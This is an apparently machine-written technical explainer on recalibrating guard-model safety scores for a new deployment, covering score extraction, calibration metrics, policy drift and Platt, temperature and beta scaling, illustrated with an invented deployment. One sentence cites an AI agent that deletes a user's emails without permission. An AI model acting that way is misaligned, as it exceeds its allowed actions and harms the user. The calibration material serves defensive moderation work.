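# Recalibrating a guard model for a new deployment with few labeled examples

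## What a guard model's score is and what recalibration changes

A guard model is a classifier that judges whether a message to or from an AI system breaks a safety policy. It usually runs beside a chatbot and reads the user's prompt before the chatbot answers, or the answer before the user sees it. The surrounding software then blocks the message, passes it or sends it to a human reviewer. Most current guard models are language models fine-tuned on safe and unsafe examples. Examples with downloadable weights include Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard.

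The organization that trains a guard model (the developer) is often not the one that deploys it (the operator), and the two may disagree about what counts as unsafe. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the social network X, which permits consensual adult sexual content if the poster labels it, while some communities on Reddit restrict such content. Few operators can afford to train their own guard model, but most can afford a few hundred local labels, which are people's judgments of whether messages from the operator's traffic are safe or unsafe under its policy. Recalibration leaves the guard model unchanged and uses these labels to fit a function that converts the model's score for "unsafe", a number between 0 and 1, into a probability that is correct for the new deployment.

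### Where the score comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Many guard models have instructions that demand "safe" or "unsafe", or "yes" or "no", as the first token of the answer. To obtain a score, software takes the logits z of those two tokens alone and normalizes them again. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, use this formula, which for two labels reads:

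score = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

Logits of 3 for "unsafe" and 1 for "safe" give a score of 0.88. The score depends only on the difference between the logits, z_unsafe − z_safe, which is 2 here. This difference equals the log-odds, log(score/(1 − score)), and several correction methods work on it rather than on the score.

Renormalizing discards the probability the model gave to other tokens. A model that puts 6% on "unsafe", 2% on "safe" and 92% on unrelated words gets a score of 0.75, the same as one that puts 75% and 25% on the two labels. Developers have adjusted the calculation in different ways. IBM's guard model, described in *Granite Guardian* (2024), takes the 20 most likely tokens, adds up the probabilities of those containing "yes" or "no" in any capitalization, and then normalizes. The formula in *ShieldGemma* (2024) has two extra settings, a temperature that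 sharpens or flattens the score and a constant that pulls it toward one half. If "yes" has probability 0.9 and "no" 0.1, a constant of 0.1 lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.83. Google left both settings neutral in its own tests. Two operators with the same weights can get different scores for the same message, so it helps to settle on one calculation before paying for labels.

A guard model's score can also depend on how its instructions are worded. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (Weng, Li and Martin, 2026) tested seven vision-language models on 15 wordings of one classification task. The standard deviation of an input's score across the wordings averaged 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark. These were general-purpose models, and a guard model trained on a single template may respond differently to rewording. Still, an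 operator should assume that a correction fitted under one template works only for that template.

Other guard models have a classification head, a small final layer that outputs class probabilities instead of writing an answer. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a system for Bangla-language prompts, uses a simpler classifier, a logistic model on text features. The system refuses a prompt if the unsafe score reaches 0.43, sends it to review if no class has a probability above 0.55, and allows the rest. How a guard model produces its score hardly matters for recalibration, as long as riskier messages get higher scores.

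Some interfaces give the operator a verdict without a score. The generative version of Qwen3Guard writes "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe" as text, and the operator chooses between a strict mode, which counts controversial messages as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts them as safe (Qwen Team, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). Wang and Li (2025) argue in *OpenGuardrails*, a paper about a competing product, that this design rules out an adjustable threshold because the first output token carries no verdict. That is true if the operator sees only the text, but an operator who runs the model from its weights can read the token probabilities at the later position where the verdict word appears. That operator then has to decide how to treat the probability of "controversial".

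Hosted services vary more in what they return. OpenAI's returns a flag and a score from 0 to 1 for each of 13 harm categories, according to its *Moderation* guide, where a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence in the worked example. Kivlichan's announcement of the model for OpenAI, *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, presents these scores as better estimates of the probability that content "violates the relevant policies". Those policies may not include the operator's own. Amazon's service returns one of four confidence levels (none, low, medium or high), and the operator picks which levels to block, according to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. Microsoft's returns a severity of 0, 2, 4 or 6, or any integer from 0 to 7 on request, according to its *Content Safety Service* reference.

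Severity is different from probability. An insult can be mild even when it is certainly an insult, and an ambiguous question about explosives can be probably innocent but very serious if it is not. Google's *Safety and content filters* page lists separate scores for the probability and severity of harm. An operator who gets only levels can still count what share of the messages at each level breaks the local policy. Recalibration then gives a table of four or eight numbers, one for each level, and cannot distinguish between two messages at the same level.

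### An invented deployment

Later sections return to the following invented deployment. An operator receives 100,000 messages a day, has installed a guard model made elsewhere, and can pay for 400 local labels. The table gives the true state of the traffic under the operator's policy. The operator does not know these values and wants to learn them from the labels.

| Score | Messages a day | Violations | Safe messages | Share that violate |
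|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 95,000 | 475 | 94,525 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 4,000 | 800 | 3,200 | 20% |
| Above 0.9 | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| All | 100,000 | 1,975 | 98,025 | about 2% |

The last figure, 2%, is the prevalence, the share of traffic that is unsafe under the operator's policy. Each threshold has two error rates. The false-positive rate is the share of safe messages the system flags, and the miss rate is the share of unsafe messages it lets through. If the operator flags every message that scores above 0.1, the system catches 1,500 of the 1,975 violations, or 76%, so the miss rate is 24%. It also flags 3,500 of the 98,025 safe messages, a false-positive rate of 3.6%. At a threshold of 0.9, it catches 35% of violations with a false-positive rate of 0.3%.

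At the 0.1 threshold, 70% of flagged messages are safe, even though the false-positive rate is only 3.6%, because safe messages outnumber violations by about fifty to one.

### Ranking and calibration

Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0 traces a curve of error rates, from flagging nothing to flagging everything. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes this curve as the chance that a random unsafe message scores above a random safe one. If two unsafe messages score 0.9 and 0.4 and three safe ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the unsafe message scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the invented deployment, AUROC is about 0.87 if we know only each message's score band and count ties as half.

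AUROC measures only how well a model ranks messages. A model is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that 70% of the messages it scores at 0.7 are unsafe. A reliability diagram groups messages into bands by score and plots each band's average score against the share of its messages that were unsafe. Suppose the average scores in the deployment's three bands are 0.01, 0.50 and 0.95. The observed unsafe shares are 0.005, 0.20 and 0.70, so the guard model overstates the risk in every band, and all three points lie below the diagonal where a calibrated model's points would fall.

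Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between score and frequency, with each bin weighted by its share of messages. Here the gaps are 0.005, 0.30 and 0.25, and

ECE = 0.95 × 0.005 + 0.04 × 0.30 + 0.01 × 0.25 ≈ 0.019

An ECE below 2% looks excellent, yet the scores are off by 25 to 30 percentage points for every message the operator might consider flagging. The quiet 95% of traffic drowns them out. On benchmarks, where unsafe examples are far more common, the figures run higher, and all nine guard models that Liu and colleagues tested averaged above 10%. (Their version compares the model's confidence in its chosen label, safe or unsafe, with how often that label is right.)

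Log loss, also called negative log-likelihood, is the average over messages of −log of the probability that the model gave to the true label. The loss is 0.11 for an unsafe message with a score of 0.9, 0.69 for one with a score of 0.5, and 4.6 for one with a score of 0.01, so confident mistakes dominate the average. Log loss also reflects how well the scores rank unsafe messages above safe ones, which ECE does not, so it is safer than ECE for comparing corrections.

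A model can be well calibrated without ranking messages well, and the reverse is also possible. A model that gave every message in the invented deployment a score of 0.01975 would have an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, which would make it useless as a filter. On real data, Weng and colleagues found that a constant score had a lower average ECE on both of their benchmarks than the average over 15 prompts, although the average over prompts ranked inputs much better, with an AUROC of 0.73. Conversely, a model that scored every unsafe message 0.02 and every safe one 0.01 would rank them perfectly, but an operator who read the scores as probabilities would let everything through.

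### From probabilities to a threshold

How high a probability justifies a flag depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Let p be the probability that a message is unsafe, C_fp the cost of flagging a safe message and C_miss the cost of letting an unsafe one through, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the message has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fp. Passing it has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

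(1 − p) × C_fp < p × C_miss, that is, when p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_miss)

An operator for whom a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm should flag messages above a probability of 0.1. In the deployment, this means flagging the middle and upper bands, where 20% and 70% of messages violate the policy. Counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 9, the daily total is 3,500 + 9 × 475 = 7,775, compared with 11,775 for flagging the upper band alone. The middle band is worth flagging whenever a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm, and the lowest band only when it is more than 199 times as bad.

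The rule needs a calibrated p. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a miss a loss of 2, so that the threshold is one third. A message with a raw score of 0.6 is well above it. But if the message is typical of its band, its real chance of being a violation is 20%, and flagging it has an expected loss of 0.8, against 0.4 for letting it pass. Preset thresholds, such as the 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 that Wang and Li offer, also correspond to particular losses only if the score is calibrated. In that case, 0.3 would suit an operator who considers a miss 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.7 would suit one who considers it less than half as bad.

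Even with calibrated probabilities, an operator must choose a threshold by deciding how bad a false alarm is relative to a missed harmful message. A cutoff of 0.5 treats the two as equally bad. Calibration also doesn't guarantee an error rate on new traffic. Weng and colleagues chose thresholds that kept the false-positive rate within 5% on one benchmark, but when they applied them unchanged to another, the average rate exceeded 5% for both calibrated and uncalibrated scores. An operator can also find a good threshold without probabilities by counting errors on labeled examples at several cutoffs, as Ding and colleagues did when they picked a separate cutoff for each of three levels of strictness. This is enough for a single decision if the relative importance of the two errors is fixed. Probabilities are worth the extra work when that importance differs between products or changes over time,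 or when a reviewer has to decide which messages to read first.

### What no rescaling can change

Most recalibration methods fit an increasing function g to the score. If g is strictly increasing, then g(a) > g(b) exactly when a > b, so every pair of messages keeps its order and AUROC stays the same. The trade-off curve between false-positive rate and miss rate also stays the same, because the messages with scores above a threshold t are the same ones with recalibrated scores above g(t). The operator could therefore get any combination of the two rates available after recalibration by choosing a different cutoff on the raw score.

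Recalibration moves the operating point, the place on the curve where a given threshold lands. If it turns scores of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.05 into 0.70, 0.20 and 0.005, a system that flags messages above 0.5 goes from flagging two of the three to flagging one, though their order is the same. In the deployment, replacing the three bands' average scores with the observed frequencies lowers ECE from 0.019 to zero and log loss from 0.068 to 0.056 (treating all messages in a band alike). The cost rule then gives the right answer for any costs the operator enters. At a false-positive rate of 3.6%, the system still catches 76% of violations.

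The other 24% of violations have scores below 0.1. There are 475 of them, mixed with 94,525 safe messages. Lowering the threshold separates them from the safe messages only to the extent that the guard model gives them higher scores. If scores within that band are unrelated to whether a message is a violation, catching half of these violations means flagging about 47,500 more messages a day. Catching them with fewer flags would then require information that the score does not contain.

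## When recalibration can correct for different label definitions

Whether a guard model's score contains the information an operator needs depends on how the deployment differs from the developer's training data. Here x is a message and y is its label, with y = 1 for unsafe. P is the developer's distribution of labeled messages, and Q is the operator's. P(y = 1 | x) is the probability that the developer's annotators would label x unsafe, and Q(y = 1 | x) is the same probability for the operator's annotators. Both can be strictly between 0 and 1 because annotators disagree and a message's wording often leaves its purpose unclear.

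### Label shift, covariate shift and posterior drift

Wang and Ning (2025), in *Transfer Learning for Classification under Decision Rule Drift*, set out three assumptions that statisticians commonly make about such differences. Under label shift, only the share of unsafe messages changes:

P(x | y) = Q(x | y), but P(y) ≠ Q(y)

A developer might train on data that is half unsafe, while 2% of the operator's messages are unsafe. This difference is label shift if the operator's unsafe messages look like the developer's, and so do the safe ones.

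Under covariate shift, the mix of messages changes but the label of any given message does not:

P(y | x) = Q(y | x), but P(x) ≠ Q(x)

A hospital helpline will receive far more questions about drugs and injuries than the general chat services its guard model was made for, but the hospital and the model's developer may still agree on how to label every one of those questions.

Under posterior drift, the same message has a different chance of an unsafe label:

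P(y | x) ≠ Q(y | x)

An explicit short story may be unsafe for a homework tutor and safe for a fiction-writing site.

A difference in label definitions is a form of posterior drift. Suppose the tutor's annotators and the fiction site's annotators label the same batch of messages, so P(x) = Q(x). If 95% of the tutor's annotators would mark the explicit story unsafe and 5% of the fiction site's would, the probability of an unsafe label given that story is 0.95 for the tutor and 0.05 for the fiction site. Covariate shift requires these probabilities to be equal, so it doesn't fit. Label shift doesn't fit either, because it requires the distribution of messages within each class to stay the same, and moving explicit stories from the unsafe class to the safe class changes both distributions.

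For *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) had annotators label one set of images under five policies, and the share labeled unsafe ranged from 0% to 59%. An operator who finds more violations than the developer did therefore can't conclude that the traffic is worse. Definitions can also differ on narrower points. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes an audit of benchmark labels that contradicted the policy under test. The grounds for changing a label included that a response discussed a harmful topic without giving usable instructions, or that cybersecurity content had a defensive purpose.

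Label shift and a new label definition both change P(y | x). Under label shift, a message that is equally common among safe and unsafe messages has a 50% chance of being unsafe when half the traffic is unsafe, and a 2% chance when 2% of the traffic is unsafe. But label shift multiplies every message's odds of being unsafe by the same factor, so a single number corrects all of them. A new definition can raise the odds for some messages and lower them for others.

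Covariate shift needs correction only because real scores are approximations of P(y = 1 | x). For example, a guard model that overestimates the risk of messages with medical vocabulary can look well calibrated on general chat, where such messages are rare, and still score far too high on a helpline.

### When one score is enough

Scott (2018), in *A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation*, gives the condition under which a changed policy leaves the best ranking of messages intact. There must be a strictly increasing function φ such that, for every message x,

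P(y = 1 | x) = φ(Q(y = 1 | x))

Because φ is increasing, the operator and the developer rank messages in the same order, from least to most likely to be unsafe. Any cutoff on the operator's probabilities therefore flags the same messages as some cutoff on the developer's, so recalibration loses nothing and the operator needs labels only to find φ.

The condition allows the mix of messages to change at the same time, and label shift always satisfies it. Scott considers someone who can follow up on only a fixed share of cases and wants to catch as many positives as possible. Under the condition, the best rule is to take the highest-scoring cases, and the cutoff can be set from unlabeled traffic alone. In the invented deployment, reviewers who can read 1,000 messages a day would read the upper band and find 700 violations. The operator needs labels to learn that number or to decide whether the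 middle band is worth reading too.

Scott's result concerns the true probabilities, but a guard model's score only estimates the true probability under the developer's policy. The score can therefore rank messages badly for an operator, either because the correct ranking differs between the two policies or because the model ranks messages badly even under the developer's policy.

Moving a line on a single severity scale can satisfy the condition. Suppose each message has a severity v, annotators perceive it with some random error, and they mark the message unsafe if the perceived severity is above a line c. If the error follows a logistic distribution with scale 1, the log-odds of an unsafe label are v − c. With the developer's line at 3 and the operator's at 5,

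operator's log-odds = v − 5 = developer's log-odds − 2

A message of severity 5 has a probability of 0.88 under the developer's policy and 0.50 under the operator's. For a message of severity 3, the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.12. Subtracting 2 from the developer's log-odds gives the operator's log-odds for every message. If the operator's annotators are more consistent than the developer's, the relation between the two log-odds also has a slope above 1, but it is still increasing.

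Recalibration is less reliable in practice when the two lines are far apart. At severities 7 and 9, the developer's probabilities are 0.982 and 0.998. An operator with a line at 8 has to separate these messages by score, and a small error in the model's output would hide the 0.016 difference. Binary training labels don't record which of two clearly unsafe messages is worse.

Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes draw a line of this kind in different places. Its developers trained versions of the model on different ratios of safe to unsafe examples and marked as controversial the items on which the versions disagreed. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives results as F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged messages that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe messages that the model flags). On prompts from ToxicChat, a benchmark with permissive labels, the largest version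 scores 82.8 in loose mode and 68.9 in strict mode. On Aegis, which has stricter labels, it scores 76.0 in loose mode and 91.4 in strict mode. Using the mode that better matched the labels raised F1 by about 14 points on ToxicChat and 15 points on Aegis.

### Adding or dropping a category

Many policies differ in what they cover as well as how strict they are. One of Piao and colleagues' five policies permits sexually suggestive images but forbids gratuitous violence and the promotion of self-harm. An operator may also add a category that the developer never considered. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that deletes emails without the user's permission, which breaks rules for agents but may not count as harmful content.

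Suppose the developer forbids both explicit fiction and advice on drug doses, while the operator forbids only the advice. For simplicity, suppose also that all 4,000 messages in the middle band of the invented deployment have a score of 0.6, and that 3,200 are requests for explicit fiction and 800 are requests for drug doses. Under the operator's policy, the fiction requests are all safe and the dosage requests are all unsafe.

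A recalibration function takes only the score as input, so it must return the same number for all 4,000 messages. The number with the lowest log loss is the average:

Q(y = 1 | score = 0.6) = 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2

A score of 0.2 for every message is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish the two kinds of request. The operator can either flag all 4,000 messages, with 3,200 false alarms, or flag none and miss 800 violations. A filter that could recognize the category would make no errors here. Labeling 40,000 examples instead of 400 would only make the estimate of 0.2 more precise.

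The average also depends on the mix of messages, so the correct probability can change even when the policy and the guard model stay the same. If a writing contest doubles the number of fiction requests, 800 of the 7,200 messages at this score are violations, and the correct probability falls from 20% to 11%.

The two policies can even rank messages in opposite orders. For example, an operator might allow fiction requests, which score 0.8, but forbid dosage requests, which score 0.4, and requests for weapon instructions, which score 0.95. No increasing function of the score fits these labels. A function that is high at 0.4, low at 0.8 and high again at 0.95 would fit them, but only if no other kind of message has those scores.

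### Adjusting the log-odds with a few features

A model of posterior drift by Maity, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *A linear adjustment based approach to posterior drift in transfer learning*, allows the two policies to disagree in a limited number of ways. On the log-odds scale, the target probability (here the operator's) equals the source probability (the developer's) plus a linear term:

log-odds of Q(y = 1 | x) = log-odds of P(y = 1 | x) + β₁T₁(x) + … + β_dT_d(x)

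The T's are message features that the analyst chooses, and the β's are unknown coefficients. The analyst estimates the coefficients by running a logistic regression of the local labels on the features, with the source log-odds held fixed.

If the only feature is a constant, the formula adds the same number to every message's log-odds, which is the correction for label shift. Platt scaling adds the source log-odds as a second feature, so it fits a slope as well as a constant. Neither method can reorder messages unless Platt scaling's fitted slope is negative.

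A regression that includes features describing the content can reorder messages. If the coefficient is −3 for fiction requests and +2 for dosage requests, a score of 0.6 (log-odds 0.41) is corrected to 0.07 for a fiction request and 0.92 for a dosage request. The operator now needs to know each message's category, so this is no longer recalibration of a single score.

Few local labels can be enough because they pay only for the coefficients. The developer's data has already taught the model how language relates to harm. Maity and colleagues bound the expected excess error, meaning the additional mistakes compared with the best possible classifier, by a constant times

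(r√(log n) + √(d/n))^(1+α)

Here n is the number of target labels, d is the number of coefficients, r is the error of the source model, and α is larger when few messages are close to a 50% chance of being unsafe. With 400 labels, √(d/n) is 0.07 for two coefficients and 0.16 for ten. Keeping it at 0.07 with ten coefficients would take 2,000 labels. These values show how the bound grows but are not error rates, because the constant is unknown and gets worse when violations are rare. A matching lower bound shows that no method can do much better in the worst case.

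No number of local labels removes the term in r, so a guard model that estimates its own developer's policy badly remains a problem. The value of n matters even if the two policies are identical, because the operator needs labels to find that out. In Maity and colleagues' simulations, with 2,000 source examples and 100 target examples by default, the unadjusted source model was slightly more accurate when the two populations barely differed, but its accuracy fell as the difference grew.

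Their test on real data was to predict deaths within ten years in UK Biobank, a British health database. The source group was 233,810 people who identified as White, and the target group was 10,699 who identified as Asian, 2.3% of whom died. A random forest trained on the source group had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on deaths and on survivors) of 67.1% in the target group. One trained on the target group alone reached 66.4%, and the adjusted source model reached 76.1%. AUROC was 0.814 before and after the adjustment, so the improvement came from a different operating point. The adjusted model correctly identified 82% of deaths instead of 50%, and 70% of survivors instead of 84%. Deaths were about as common in the target group as violations are in the invented deployment, but the target group included about 250 deaths, while 400 random messages from the deployment would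 include about eight violations.

An adjustment of the wrong form can also make a classifier worse. Wang and Ning guard against this by splitting the target data in half. They fit an adjusted classifier and a purely local one on one half, then use the other half to choose between these and the original. An operator can choose between a recalibrated score and the raw one in the same way, although half of 400 labels is a small sample for either fitting or choosing.

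### A test with three levels of strictness

Ding and colleagues built the FlexBench benchmark to measure how well guard models perform when strictness changes. Its 4,000 test items come from public moderation datasets. Half are prompts and half are prompts with responses. Annotators placed each item in one of five severity tiers: benign, low, moderate, high or extreme. The strict regime treats everything above benign as unsafe, the moderate regime everything above low, and the loose regime only the top two tiers. Each item therefore has three labels that differ only in the threshold applied to a single severity scale. Recalibration has the best chance of correcting this kind of posterior drift.

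Ding and colleagues tuned the three thresholds for guard models that give a score, using a validation split of 400 items. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts still fell from 83.0 in the strict regime to 67.1 in the loose one. They conclude that choosing new thresholds does not make such models stable when the definition of unsafe changes.

The F1 figures support this conclusion less well than they seem to, because the share of unsafe items changes between regimes. Half of the items are benign and the other four tiers are equally common, so the unsafe share is 50%, 37.5% and 25%. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) writes F1 as a function of prevalence and the two error rates. With prevalence π, recall r and false-positive rate f, an equivalent form is

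F1 = 2πr / (πr + π + (1 − π)f)

When unsafe items become rarer, the same false-positive rate produces more false alarms for each correct flag, and F1 falls. In an example from *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026), F1 drops from 0.842 to 0.016 when only prevalence changes. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) points out that averaging the F1 scores of the safe and unsafe classes does not solve the problem, because both scores still depend on prevalence.

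The table compares Ding and colleagues' results, which all use tuned thresholds, to two calculated baselines. One baseline flags everything, and the other has 85% recall and a 20% false-positive rate in every regime.

| F1 on FlexBench | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |
| Constant error rates | 82.9 | 77.9 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3Guard, prompts | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
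| FlexGuard, prompts | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3Guard, responses | 69.2 | 81.2 | 79.5 |
| FlexGuard, responses | 75.8 | 82.7 | 82.4 |

A classifier with constant error rates would lose 13.5 points of F1 between the strict and loose regimes from the change in prevalence alone, compared with Qwen3Guard's 16. This estimate depends on the error rates assumed, since other pairs also give an F1 of 83 in the strict regime. The loss would be 10 points with a recall of 80% and about 16 with a recall of 90%. Most of Qwen3Guard's fall on prompts may therefore have nothing to do with how well it handles a looser definition.

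On responses, Qwen3Guard's F1 rises by 10 points while the unsafe share halves, so prevalence cannot explain the rise. The likely reason is that the model's score poorly separates mildly risky responses from benign ones, which matters only in the strict regime.

Comparing two models within one regime avoids the problem, since the prevalence is the same for both. FlexGuard, Ding and colleagues' own model, beats Qwen3Guard on prompts by 1 point in the strict regime and by 11 in the loose one. Evidently, the prompts contain information about severity that Qwen3Guard's score misses. FlexGuard was trained on examples that a language model had graded for severity, and it outputs a number from 0 to 100. With fixed cutoffs of 20, 40 and 60 and no tuning, it scored 80.6, 83.6 and 76.6 on prompts. However, its training used the same five-tier scheme as the benchmark, so its lead could be smaller under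 someone else's policy.

Tuning also made some results worse. On responses in the moderate regime, the F1 of WildGuard, another open guard model, fell from 77.54 with its default decisions to 54.55 after tuning, exactly the value for flagging everything. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that when a score carries no information, the threshold that maximizes F1 flags every item. It also shows that for calibrated scores, the best threshold is half of the highest F1 the classifier can reach. When an operator tunes for F1, the threshold therefore depends on prevalence and model quality rather than on the relative harm of false positives and false negatives.

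### Checking the condition on local labels

AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence, so it is a better starting point for an operator who wants to know whether a new cutoff will be enough. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) uses it to separate the errors that a new cutoff can fix from those it can't. The study tested 14 open models that accept images on requests with photographs, in pairs of one safe and one dangerous scene. In one pair, the user asks for camera settings to photograph trains. The safe photograph is taken from above a rail yard, and the dangerous one from the track. Qwen3.5-2B gave these scenes unsafe probabilities of 8.5% and 26.9%, so it ranked them correctly but called both safe because its cutoff was 50%.

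Over 600 such pairs, the model's labels were right 69.8% of the time. The best single threshold would have raised this to 79.0%. The model's AUROC was 0.859, and Barrios and Barrios attribute the gap between 79.0% and 85.9% to overlap between the scores of safe and unsafe scenes, which only a better score can reduce. Some gap is normal even for a good score, since picking the riskier of two scenes is easier than judging one. An operator can calculate the same three numbers from local labels, using balanced accuracy if violations are rare. If accuracy is much higher at the best threshold than at the current one, moving the threshold will help.

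AUROC can be low because the guard model is weak or because the operator's policy differs from the developer's. Annotators can distinguish these causes by labeling the same messages twice, once under the developer's published policy and once under the operator's. If AUROC is 0.92 under the developer's policy and 0.75 under the operator's, the difference comes from the definitions, because the messages and scores are identical.

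The operator can next fit one recalibration function and calculate residuals by category. A residual is the label (1 or 0) minus the recalibrated probability. If the condition holds and the score is good, residuals average about zero in every category. Suppose the operator labels 80 messages from the middle band in the fiction example and finds 64 safe fiction requests and 16 unsafe dosage requests. The recalibrated probability is 0.2 for all of them. The average residual is −0.2 for fiction and +0.8 for dosage advice, but the average over all 80 is zero, so a check of overall calibration would not reveal the problem.

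People should assign the categories for this check because guard models often do it poorly. Mo and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard on a benchmark with 15 categories of harm. Its F1 was 80.2 for the unsafe class but averaged 26.6 over the individual categories. Part of the gap exists because the model learned a different list of categories. More than a third of the unsafe examples belonged to several categories, so an operator should let annotators choose more than one.

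AUROC within each category helps interpret the residuals. If the score ranks messages well inside every category but the average residuals differ, the operator uses a different threshold for each category, and a separate constant for each may be enough. Barrios and Barrios found a similar pattern on a benchmark with six photographs for each request. Subtracting the average score of each request's photographs raised mean AUROC across the 14 models from 0.749 to 0.834. When they shuffled photographs between requests, the mean was 0.765. If the score ranks messages no better than chance inside a category, no constant will help there.

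The number of labels limits all of these checks. With eight violations among 400 random messages, an AUROC of 0.87 has a standard error of about 0.08, so a fall to 0.75 could be chance. Residuals are easier to interpret when enough labels fall in one category. At a recalibrated probability of 0.2, the average of five residuals has a standard error of 0.18. With 16 residuals, the standard error falls to 0.10, and an average of +0.8 is easy to distinguish from chance. A random draw of 400 messages would include only about 16 from the whole middle band, so an operator who suspects a difference in categories has to label more messages from that band.

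## Platt scaling and temperature scaling

If residuals show no large differences between categories, a single increasing function of the score can serve for all messages. With about eight violations among 400 random labels, the operator can estimate only a very simple one. Platt scaling has two parameters, a and b:

p = σ(a × logit(s) + b)

Here s is the guard model's score, logit(s) is its log-odds, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns log-odds back into a probability.

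### Logistic regression on the log-odds

Platt (1999) proposed the method for support vector machines, classifiers whose output can be any real number. Some later descriptions, including *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026), put the score itself into the formula instead of its log-odds. If the score is already a probability, no choice of parameters then leaves a perfectly calibrated score unchanged, as *Improving the Finite Sample Estimation of Average Treatment Effects* (2024) points out. For example, a curve of this kind that keeps 0.01 and 0.99 in place turns 0.20 into 0.06. In simulations with a perfect base model, *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) found that using the raw score did poorly and that taking the log-odds first largely fixed the problem. Operators using a software library should check which version it fits.

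To fit a and b, the operator runs the guard model on the labeled messages and records each one's log-odds, x = z_unsafe − z_safe. Logistic regression with x as its only feature then finds the values that minimize the total log loss,

L(a, b) = −Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The usual algorithm starts at a = 1 and b = 0, computes p for each example, and adjusts both parameters until the loss stops falling. The loss is convex, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. A careless implementation can still fail numerically, for instance by taking the logarithm of zero when p rounds to 1. *A note on Platt's probabilistic outputs for support vector machines* (Lin, Lin and Weng, 2007) gives an algorithm that avoids these problems and provably converges.

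At the minimum, Σ(p − y) and Σ(p − y)x are both zero. The first condition means the fitted probabilities add up to the number of unsafe labels. The second means the errors have no linear trend along the log-odds scale.

The constant b multiplies every message's odds of being unsafe by e^b, which corrects scores that are consistently too high or too low. The slope a corrects overconfidence or underconfidence. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91 and 0.01 becomes 0.09.

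### Smoothed targets

Ordinary logistic regression fails if every unsafe example in the sample scores higher than every safe one. Increasing the slope a then always lowers the loss, so a grows without limit and the fitted probabilities approach 0 and 1. Small samples can separate like this by chance. Platt scaling normally avoids the problem by replacing the labels 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme targets.

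To derive them, take the N₊ examples with an unsafe label and let θ be the probability that such an example really is unsafe. Suppose that before seeing any labels, every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After N₊ unsafe labels and no safe ones, the density of θ is proportional to θ^N₊, and its mean is

t₊ = ∫θ^(N₊+1) dθ / ∫θ^N₊ dθ = (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2)

The same argument for the N₋ safe examples gives them a probability of (N₋ + 1)/(N₋ + 2) of being safe, so their target for "unsafe" is t₋ = 1/(N₋ + 2). With 8 unsafe and 392 safe labels,

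t₊ = 9/10 = 0.9 and t₋ = 1/394 ≈ 0.0025

The operator uses these numbers as targets in the loss in place of y. Pushing an unsafe example's probability above 0.9 now raises its loss, so the slope stays finite. The average fitted probability rises only from 2% to 2.05%, because the targets add up to 8.2 instead of 8.

### Fitting one, two or three parameters

Fixing a at 1 gives intercept-only calibration, which is the right form for label shift. Fixing b at 0 gives temperature scaling. Most papers write this as dividing the logits by a temperature T = 1/a. A temperature above 1 moves scores toward one half.

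Beta calibration has three parameters:

p = σ(a log s − b log(1 − s) + c), with a and b at least 0

When s is near 0, log(1 − s) hardly varies, so a controls the low scores, and b controls the high ones for the same reason. If a = b, the formula reduces to Platt scaling on the log-odds, as *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* (2023) notes. According to *Random Forest Calibration* (2025), fitting the formula amounts to a logistic regression with two features.

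The table shows what each variant would produce in the invented deployment if the operator could label all 100,000 messages. For simplicity, each message has its band's average score (0.01, 0.50 or 0.95).

| Correction | Fitted values | Lowest band | Middle band | Upper band | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.010 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.068 |
| Temperature only | T = 0.92 | 0.007 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.068 |
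| Intercept only | b = −1.28 | 0.003 | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.057 |
| Platt scaling | a = 0.83, b = −1.46 | 0.005 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.056 |
| Beta calibration | a = 0.87, b = 0.73, c = −1.29 | 0.005 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.056 |
| True share of violations | | 0.005 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.056 |

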